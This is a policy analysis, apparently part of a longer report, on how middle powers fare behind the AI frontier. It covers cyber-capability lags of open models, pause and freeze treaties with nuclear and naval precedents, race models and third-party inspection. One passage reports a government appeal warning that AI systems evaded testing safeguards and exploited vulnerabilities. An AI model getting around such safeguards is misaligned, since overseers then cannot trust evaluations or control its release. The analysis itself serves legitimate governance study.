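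The economic loss could be much smaller than the gap in capability. Imagine a hospital group with 100 security jobs. Eighty take an expert an hour or less, 15 take two to five hours, and five take six to ten hours. At the faster rate, the model four months behind can handle 95 of them and the model twelve months behind can handle 80. A nearly sixfold gap in capability therefore leaves a fifth of the jobs that the model can't do, and the hospitals could still pay people to do those.

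The loss could also be much larger when a country is defending against an attack. If one of the five longest jobs is finding the flaw that an attacker will use, a model that handles the other 95 may not prevent the attack. A defender can also lose because the attacker has better AI, whereas a hospital's patients are no worse off when an American hospital has better AI. RUSI likewise makes an exception for some military uses, where even milliseconds could matter. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht thinks that economic ties are enough while AI remains mainly civilian, but that countries may need near-frontier models to resist AI-powered aggression.

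The gap in capability also depends on the speed of progress, so it can grow even as the lag shrinks. AISI found that recent open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Measured by the midpoints of these ranges, the lag fell from eight months to 5.5. If the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 over the same period, the gap grew slightly, with the best models going from handling tasks twice as long as open models could to tasks 2.25 times as long. If progress was at the faster rate throughout, the gap shrank from 3.3 times to 2.25.

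### Whether a few months matter in cyber defence

AISI tested the models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability at the level of a February model, although its overall ability was closer to that of a December model. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits.

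AISI warns that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The warning applies most to organisations that can use the best models before criminals can download similar ones. A country without access to the best models doesn't get that time to prepare.

Suppose a power company needs three months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and an equally good open model appears after four months. An American company with access to the new model finishes a month before criminals get the open one. A foreign company without access can't start until the open model appears, so it is exposed to criminals for three months. If a hostile state had an equally good model from the beginning, the foreign company would be exposed to that state for seven months.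 If the open model took twelve months to appear, the company's exposure to the state would rise to 15 months, while its exposure to criminals would still be three.

Shared software reduces the danger, because a foreign company can install fixes for flaws that American defenders find. The company would get less help with old or locally written control systems that nobody in the United States uses.

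The lag may also be longer for harder attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. AISI had cautioned that its result for GLM-5.2 did not predict how later open models would perform.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Scores on general tests cannot measure how much a country loses, so the most useful evidence would come from a trial in ordinary workplaces. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals, factories and government offices either the best available model or an open model from four or twelve months earlier, then compare output, errors and costs. If the differences were small and stayed small as models improved, adopting older open models would be enough for most of the economy.

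To measure the effect on security, testers could have one team use a frontier model to attack a copy of a power company's network. Defenders would use the same model in some runs and an older open one in others. If many more attacks succeeded when defenders used the older model, a government could justify paying for guaranteed frontier access for critical services, even if the country's factories did not need it.

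Testers could estimate how much open models depend on copying by comparing how far they lag behind the best American models before and after American companies restrict access to those models. They would need private tests, full-quality versions of the open models, and access to the restricted models. Delays caused by chip controls could be mistaken for the effect of losing access, so the comparison should include developers with enough chips.

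Prices and profits would show who captures the gains from AI. If frontier developers could raise prices without losing customers to open models, the premium would be large and the developers would capture more of the gains. If competition kept prices close to the cost of running the models, more of the gains would go to the companies that use AI, wherever they are.

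## Whether states behind the frontier favour restraint or resist a freeze

If falling behind the frontier harms a country, one that cannot catch up has a reason to want the leaders to slow down, but also a reason to distrust any agreement that freezes everyone at their current level. These reasons lead to opposite predictions about how middle powers will respond to proposals to limit AI.

### The two predictions

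The first prediction is that states with no chance of winning the race will favour restraint. An AI that escaped human control would harm Kenya as well as California, but Kenya would get few of the benefits if the race went well. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* adds that a country badly placed for an AI-driven economy might try to delay the change, for example by passing rules that cut AI companies' foreign revenue.

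The second prediction is that states hoping to catch up will reject a freeze, especially if the leading states write the rules. A freeze here means an agreement that stops or caps AI development, which would keep the current capability rankings in place.

How firmly an agreement fixes countries' rankings depends on its design. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and a follower has 20. A five-to-one ratio permanently keeps the follower at a fifth of the leader's level. A rule that lets countries keep what they had on a certain date has much the same effect. But a common cap of 100 stops only the leader, so the follower can catch up. A state behind the frontier could therefore oppose a ratio but support a cap.

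### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons fits the prediction that states behind the frontier favour restraint well. Ireland had no prospect of building a nuclear weapon, and it began the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958 and new versions over the next three years. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960, partly because they disagreed about American weapons stationed with NATO allies. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty.

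The treaty opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limited the category to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The American and Soviet drafts had no end date, but Italy and other non-nuclear allies objected. The final text ran for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it.

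India had supported the idea of a treaty but refused to sign this one, because five countries could keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else gave up the option of building them. India also had a security motive, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. It might therefore have refused even a fairer treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civil nuclear technology although it had still not signed, which greatly reduced the disadvantage of staying out.

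Brazil objected on similar grounds. Its diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro described the treaty as part of a "freezing of world power". Brazil joined only in 1998, after military rule had ended and it had agreed on mutual nuclear inspections with Argentina, its main rival. The treaty's terms had hardly changed in thirty years, so Brazil joined more because of domestic politics and the end of that rivalry than because the terms had improved.

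The NPT now has 191 parties, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, and most of them accepted an unequal rule because they had no realistic weapons programme to give up. Resistance came mainly from the few countries that could have built a bomb, including India and Brazil.

Many non-nuclear states lost patience with the promise of disarmament. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Only the Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part, and most countries under American nuclear protection stayed away. The states behind the frontier were willing to support restraint on the leaders but could not make them accept it.

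### The Washington naval ratios

The 1922 Washington naval treaty openly ranked its signatories' navies. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one, although its naval experts had wanted 70%. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific.

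Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose an unrestricted building race against a much larger economy. The treaty also forced the leading naval powers to scrap many ships. But a faction of the Japanese navy led by Katō Kanji saw the ratio as a humiliation, and its influence grew. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. In the talks that followed, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all fleets. The United States and Britain refused, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

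Japan's experience supports the second prediction, but a freeze can leave the follower closer to the leader than a race would, as Katō Tomosaburō understood. The same would be true in AI if the leader's advantage were growing. A government has to believe it would lose the race to accept a freeze for this reason, and later governments may disagree.

### What governments say about slowing AI

India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, where 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the non-binding New Delhi Declaration (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The number later rose to 91, and the text stresses shared benefits, international cooperation and respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). A country could sign it whether or not it wanted AI slowed,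 so the signatures are weak evidence for either prediction.

Governments had to be more specific in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. It asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. It also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*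 (2026).

Twenty-two leaders backed the appeal at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, the UAE and Kazakhstan among them, but not those of the United States, China or Britain. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the countries pressing hardest for global controls mostly use AI rather than develop it. President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI.

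This pattern fits the first prediction, but the appeal is for testing and oversight, which a country can support while still hoping to catch up. Governments' statements about slowing down are better evidence.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from that month's meetings. Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, while Barbados and South Africa asked to help write the rules. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo were more worried that the gap between rich and poor countries would widen.

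These speeches commit nobody. The General Assembly has voted on a related subject, autonomous weapons. In December 2023, 152 countries supported a resolution asking for a UN report on them. India was one of four countries that voted against it, and China abstained.

India is the clearest case of a state behind the frontier resisting a freeze. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that the technology ministry sees no reason to pause because India is not at the frontier. The government has selected 20 domestic model projects for support. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* describes a suspicion that a slowdown would serve American interests and leave India dependent on foreign platforms. It also suggests that India could use the moment to become an alternative supplier. That hope makes sense if a slowdown covered only the leaders, whereas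 the suspicion makes sense if it covered everyone.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, China and Brazil, met in New Delhi the same month. Its declaration asked for access, safety and cooperation but did not call for restraint on frontier development, according to *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026). The article urges India to support a temporary, verifiable pause, as long as American and Chinese companies could not use it to preserve their lead.

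Voters in rich countries seem more willing to stop. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports a poll for Politico in which about half of adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany favoured suspending further development, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. Support for a suspension was similar in the United States and the other countries, even though the United States leads the race, so a country's rank does not explain what its public wants.

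### What governments have enacted

Laws are better evidence than speeches because they impose burdens. Schwab and colleagues read the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty middle-power jurisdictions and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

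The binding rules rarely apply to the companies that build models. Prohibitions cover what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually cannot act until harm occurs. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the UAE are all in that sample, and their leaders all signed the September appeal for mandatory testing, which their own laws did not require. They have an excuse, since they host no frontier developer and a small market that imposed such a duty alone might lose access to frontier models. But because they had not imposed the duty at home, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up for restraint.

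A state can also be stricter at home than at the UN. Nigeria dismissed "paranoia" there while drafting strict duties for AI providers. Its government may object to foreigners slowing AI down but not to regulating AI at home. The survey covers only civilian rules adopted or published by 30 July 2026, so it misses any response to the autumn appeals.

### A model of when a pause pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. The pause is temporary, so one of them still wins. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally.

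A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control carries a penalty of *C*. The frontrunner's lead is Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.15/σ</sup>.

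If the winner gets everything (*W* = 1), Δ and σ are both 0.1, and both sides pause, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard 27%. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's odds rise about 4.5-fold, which raises its chance to 62%. Pausing is therefore worth 0.27 to the laggard, and racing is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The laggard races at *C* = 1, where racing is worth 0.44, and pauses at *C* = 4, where racing is worth 0.16. Pausing and racing are worth the same to it at *C* = 2.79.

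The frontrunner breaks even at 0.39, because it already has a good chance of winning and gains less from speed. The laggard must therefore fear losing control about seven times as much as the frontrunner does before it will join a pause. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to three variations.

| Case | *C* at which the frontrunner joins a mutual pause | *C* at which the laggard joins |
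|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| Lead twice as large (Δ = 0.2) | Any | 3.56 |
| Uncertainty twice as large (σ = 0.2) | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Loser keeps half the prize (*W* = 0.5) | Any | 0.89 |

States willing to join a mutual pause may still fail to reach one. In the original case, if *C* is between 2.79 and 4.31, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 4.31, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard follows. If the lead is twice as large and *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

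The laggard in the model is a superpower with a real chance of winning, more like China than Kenya, so the first prediction can still hold for states further behind, even though this laggard is harder to persuade than the frontrunner. For a state much further behind (Δ = 0.5), racing against a pausing frontrunner raises the chance of winning from 0.7% to only 2.9%. If *C* is 1, racing gains that state 0.014, compared with 0.17 for the original laggard. The model leaves out the cost of racing. If that cost were 2% of the value of winning, the more distant state would stop racing and the closer one would keep racing. With the cost included, the model produces both predictions, one for each kind of state.

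The model's result also depends on the assumptions that each government acts as a single decision-maker, that both know the value of *C*, and that the contest ends when the first state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. This evidence shows that people worry about AI, but not that any government puts *C* above the level at which it would stop. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

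### Who would govern a halt

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and give the states behind the frontier very little say. Its executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. They appoint the head of the technical body that runs the system, and either can veto that body's actions. They may add members later or invite other countries to take part in debates.

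A South Korean laboratory planning a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Countries that stayed out could not get AI chips and might face sanctions. The draft justifies the small council on the grounds that no agreement can work without these two countries and that fewer members can change the rules faster. It adds that states with particular leverage over AI development might get seats, which could mean the Netherlands or Japan.

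Their precedent for the council is the IAEA's board of governors, which has 35 members, most of them elected, and gives no country a veto. A two-member council is much more like the American and Soviet partnership that drafted the NPT.

The training limit applies equally to everyone, including the two council members, which makes the draft fairer than the NPT in one respect. But countries could keep using models they already had, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the draft would allow for any new model. The United States would therefore keep its lead through the models its companies had already trained, much as the NPT's cut-off date let five countries keep their nuclear arsenals. The authors say their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". It would stop that lead from growing, but India would have little chance of matching the models that already exist.

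*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same initial limit but would ban the possession and use of models above it as well as their development. All members would meet at least once a year to review the limit, and an international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that developers could build more advanced AI safely. The treaty would suit followers better, but leaders would be much less likely to sign because they would have to give up their best systems, including products that hundreds of millions of people use.

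### Terms that could win over resisters

The leaders could offer several concessions, and the September speeches give some idea of who might accept them.

| Term | Whom it might persuade | What it would cost the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | Bangladesh, Democratic Republic of Congo | Money, chips and training |
| Guaranteed access | Pakistan | The ability to use cut-offs as pressure |
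| Votes | Barbados, South Africa, Türkiye | Speed and control |
| An end date | India, Brazil | A deadline that might arrive before AI is safe |

**Shared benefits** have the strongest support in the model. If the loser keeps half the prize, the laggard joins a pause when *C* is 0.89 instead of 2.79. However, the model assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing, when in practice it would have to give something up. A promise to share also has to be enforceable, but Miotti's treaty commits members only to work on sharing "in good faith". Similar wording on disarmament disappointed non-nuclear states.

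Guaranteed access would be easier to provide during a halt than during a race, because the leaders would not have newer and more dangerous models to protect. Guaranteeing it would still take away the power that Washington used in June 2026. Access alone would probably not satisfy India, which wants to build its own models rather than just use American ones.

Requiring every council member to agree makes decisions slower as the council grows. If each member had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a change, two would both agree 81% of the time, but ten would all agree only 35% of the time. Under the draft agreement, an emergency change to the training limit expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, so a deadlock could be dangerous. Majority voting would avoid the deadlock, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted on their own security.

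An end date in an AI agreement gives states behind the frontier a chance to bargain again. When NPT members met in 1995 to decide the treaty's future, the non-nuclear states obtained a commitment to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. They then agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely and lost that source of pressure. But an AI agreement that expired would tempt companies to stockpile chips and prepare to race once it ended. Members could reduce that risk by continuing to monitor chips after the training limit ended.

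India might benefit most from a common cap set at today's frontier, with a right to build up to it. It could then catch up while the leaders stood still, much as Japan hoped to do with its common upper limit. The leaders would lose their advantage over time, and more countries would have models as powerful as today's best. For anyone who already considers those models dangerous, that spread would defeat much of the purpose of a halt.

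## Whether a third pole would make racing and arms control easier or harder

If India or a European coalition caught up with the frontier, the United States and China would have a new competitor. Some writers expect this to speed up the race, while others think more powers would make restraint easier. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "third pole", which covers any state or bloc with enough AI capability or control of supplies that both the United States and China have to take it into account.

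A third frontier developer, such as Leicht's Moonshot, would train models to rival the best American and Chinese ones. A supplier bloc would not train frontier models but could withhold chips, memory or chip-making tools. A mediator would check whether both powers were keeping an agreement. A mediator fits the definition of a third pole only loosely, because its influence would depend on trust, but it could affect arms control as much as the other two.

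### Adding a team to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical reason to fear a third developer. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

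In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choices. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so extra teams make everyone less careful. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to that team only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

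If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so less capable teams take more risk.

If the teams have full information, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*. If the leader took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own to overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore has a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

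The table applies these formulas to the case where enmity is 1. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Three teams, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *µ* = 6 | Three teams, *µ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 16% | 22% |

A third team usually makes disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal (*µ* above about 5) and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

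Lower enmity could outweigh the risk added by a third team. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 0.5, three teams that know only their own capability have a 25% chance of disaster, and three that know every team's capability have a 32% chance. Both figures are lower than for two teams with enmity at 1. But nothing in the model implies that a third developer would make the other two less hostile.

Joining the race can still benefit the newcomer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate each team's expected gain. With *µ* at 2, enmity at 1 and full information, two competing teams can each expect 0.29, while an equally hostile outsider can expect 0. If the outsider joins as an equal, all three can expect 0.16. A coalition could therefore have good reason to build a frontier model even if doing so raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%.

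Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams draw their capability from the same range, whereas a middle-power project would start well behind. In their model, when all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the first and second teams affects safety. A third team would therefore matter only if it might come second, in which case it could make the leader take more risks.

Other work suggests that a team behind the leaders could still be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that trailing in an idealised race led to unsafe development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on human-level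 AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford a frontier training run today, but a well-funded coalition could.

### Two powers or several

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether two great powers are safer than several. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, written during the Cold War, Waltz argued that two are safer because each knows who threatens it and responds promptly. Neither depends on its allies for survival, so both can restrain them, as the United States did in 1956 when it put financial pressure on Britain to stop the Suez invasion. In 1914, by contrast, Germany depended on Austria-Hungary and followed it into war.

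Waltz expected miscalculation among several powers, because it is unclear who will respond to a threat, and overreaction between two. He considered overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it led to unnecessary arms and perhaps limited wars. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about countries' relative strength grows with the number of powers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which would add to that uncertainty.

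Waltz's preference for overreaction is less convincing for AI. If a government overreacts to a rival's model by hurrying its developers past safety tests, the result could be an AI that nobody controls, which would be far worse than building some unnecessary missiles.

Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They held that an arms race requires each side to give the other a large share of its attention. A country with one rival can give it full attention, but if attention is divided equally, a country with two rivals can give each only half, and a country with four can give each only a quarter. More powers also form more pairs, one among two countries but ten among five, so an opponent on one issue is more often a partner on another. Deutsch and Singer still expected systems of several powers to break down eventually, but more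 slowly than a world of two tight blocs.

The argument about attention does not fit AI well. A navy may have to divide its ships between two enemies, but a better model improves a developer's position against every rival. A third developer would therefore give the other two another reason to hurry but would not divide their effort. The argument about overlapping relationships fits better, since countries such as Kazakhstan already cooperate with both the United States and China.

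Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* suggests that both sides were partly right because they meant different things by a two-power world. Power can be concentrated in two countries, and countries can also divide into two hostile camps. In Europe in the early 1970s, power was concentrated in two countries, but the Cold War blocs had loosened. Wayman compared both features with the wars of 1816–1965 and found that wars were smaller when two powers were dominant. Wars were more likely when alliances formed two camps in the twentieth century, but not in the nineteenth.

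If Wayman's findings carry over to AI, the safest arrangement might be two leading developers with many countries on good terms with both. A middle power would move the world towards that arrangement by mediating, and away from it by becoming a third leading developer. However, the findings are correlations from a small number of great powers, and they concern wars rather than technology races. Evidence on three-power systems is even thinner. Motin notes that they have received little study because modern history offers no earlier example.

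### Bringing China into nuclear limits

The United States and Russia have found it hard to add a third country to their nuclear agreements. New START, signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In 2020 the United States pressed China to join the next agreement. China had roughly 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had about 4,000 in their military stockpiles. A Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to its level. Russia wanted Britain and France included if China was. China was still not bound by any such limit when New START expired in February 2026.

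Two countries can agree to hold equal numbers of warheads, but equal numbers do not work among three countries when one fears the other two combined. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China together, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both can get what they want only if China has no warheads.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty. Suppose the United States and China each accept a limit of 100 units of computing power, and a coalition of Europe, Canada and Australia wants 20. China might count the coalition as part of the American side and ask for 120, which the United States would probably refuse. A third developer independent of both powers would cause less trouble, but nearly all the likely founders are American allies.

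More than two powers can agree on numerical limits, as the five signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty did, but only if some accept lower limits than others. A supplier bloc or mediator would not need a limit of its own, because it would not be building frontier models.

### How large a supply penalty must be

Suppose two powers agree not to race, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying (all figures here are invented). The chance that both comply is 81%. If a third, equally reliable power joins the agreement, the chance that all three comply falls to about 73%.

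A supplier bloc could instead make the first two powers more likely to comply. Suppose each power's gain from racing depends on unforeseeable events and is equally likely to be anything from −90 to +10. Racing then benefits a power one time in ten, so each complies with probability 0.9.

Suppliers threaten a penalty of *P* for racing. They have an 80% chance of detecting a violation and, if they do, a 50% chance of imposing the penalty, so a power that races faces an expected loss of 0.4*P*. For that loss to outweigh a gain of 10, *P* must be at least 25. A penalty half that size would raise each power's probability of complying to 0.95.

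| Third party | Penalty | Each of the first two complies | All developers comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Developer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Supplier bloc | 12.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Supplier bloc | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Developer that also controls supplies | 12.5 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Developer that also controls supplies | 25 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A coalition that built frontier models and controlled supplies would therefore need a penalty of about 12.5 just to undo the harm of its own entry.

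The result depends heavily on whether the suppliers would carry out their threat, and none of the countries that control chip-making seems able to withstand sustained American retaliation. If the chance that they would act fell from 50% to 10%, the penalty needed would rise from 25 to 125. A larger prize would also raise it. A government hoping for a decisive strategic advantage could believe that racing might bring a gain of 1,000, and the penalty needed would then be 2,500 even at the original 50% chance. The penalty must also take effect in time, which a cut-off of new chips might not.

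Threats to withhold supplies would also put less pressure on China than on the United States, because the United States and its allies already deny China the best chips and tools. Suppliers could offer to restore some supplies if China complied, but Washington would probably object, and the restored supplies would help China race if it later broke the agreement.

Customers could impose penalties too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team earns nothing in any round when it is caught. Suppose cutting corners doubles a team's speed and its rivals stay safe. With two teams, its market share rises from a half to two-thirds, so cutting corners is unprofitable only if the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. With three teams, its share rises from a third to a half, and the chance must exceed 33%. Inspectors therefore need to catch unsafe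 teams more often when there are more developers.

It is unrealistic to assume that the parties decide independently, because if one power began to race, the others would probably follow. If all three always made the same choice, they would comply together with probability 0.9, and adding a third developer would not lower that probability. Real parties' choices are likely to be somewhere between fully independent and identical.

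### What a neutral inspector could add

A penalty can deter a power that wants to race, but a power may race only because it thinks its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the second situation a "trust dilemma". Both sides prefer mutual restraint, so reliable verification could be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped.

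*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a similar problem with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the danger is moderate, both racing and "pacing" (holding development back so that safety research can keep up) can be equilibria. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum development speed, since each firm could keep racing because it expects the other to.

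A mediator might change those expectations. Neither power wants its rival's inspectors to see its models and research, because the inspectors could copy them. A neutral inspector could see more and report only whether each side was complying. Tran's swing states might play this role. Tran compares AI oversight to the regulation of medicines, where authorities relied on trials and monitoring even when nobody fully understood how a drug worked. But Tran offers no example of two rival powers accepting such an inspector.

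The closest precedent is an August 1986 offer by the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests, with their own experts at the test sites. The Soviet Union, which had already stopped testing, welcomed the idea. The United States wanted to continue testing and declined. The six countries could have reduced mistrust, but they had no way to persuade the United States to stop testing.

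The 1953 Korean armistice restricted new troops and weapons on both sides, and neutral inspectors monitored compliance. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as inspectors, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. They were supposed to watch five ports of entry on each side. The American-led UN Command accused the North of bringing in weapons by other routes, and in 1956 it ended inspections in the South. Inspectors of AI who could visit only declared data centres could likewise miss violations elsewhere.

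Inspection has lasted longer in the Sinai. Since 1982 an independent organisation with troops from countries such as Fiji and Colombia has monitored the limits on forces that Egypt and Israel accepted in their peace treaty. It is not fully neutral, since American civilians do much of the inspecting. Washington also gives Egypt and Israel military aid, and no outside power could reward the United States and China in the same way.

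From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. To protect secrets, they built a detector that measured radiation but showed only a red or green light, so the inspector never saw the underlying data. A similar device for AI might show whether a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model. The United States and China would both have to trust the device, and the British and Norwegian work never went beyond research and exercises.

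Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the leading powers can restrain each other without a mediator, because they expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage from its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and recommend making data centres more transparent to keep it stable. A middle power acting as an inspector could help prevent attacks based on false suspicions. If it became a third developer instead, everyone would have another project to watch, and one more government would have a reason to attack its rivals' projects.

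### Side effects

Each kind of third pole could also affect the race indirectly. Forethought warns that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could bring it sooner, presumably because they would invest more in AI themselves. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear that American talk of a race could persuade China that it has to try to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they see little public evidence that it is trying now. Alerting middle powers probably adds less danger now than it did before June 2026, because the American cut-off has already prompted many of them to plan for more independence.

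A third developer would be one more place where someone could steal a model or an accident could happen. If, to use invented figures again, each of two developers had a 5% chance of a serious theft or accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. A third developer with the same chance would raise it to 14%, and a less secure one with a 15% chance would raise it to 23%. A coalition laboratory might well be less secure at first, since it would have to hire quickly and work with several governments.

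A supplier bloc could instead push the great powers to make their own chips and tools. If the suppliers in the earlier example began with a penalty of 40, and new factories elsewhere reduced it by a fifth each year, it would fall below the required 25 during the third year. Suppliers would do better to use their leverage to obtain lasting inspections than to rely on the threat indefinitely.

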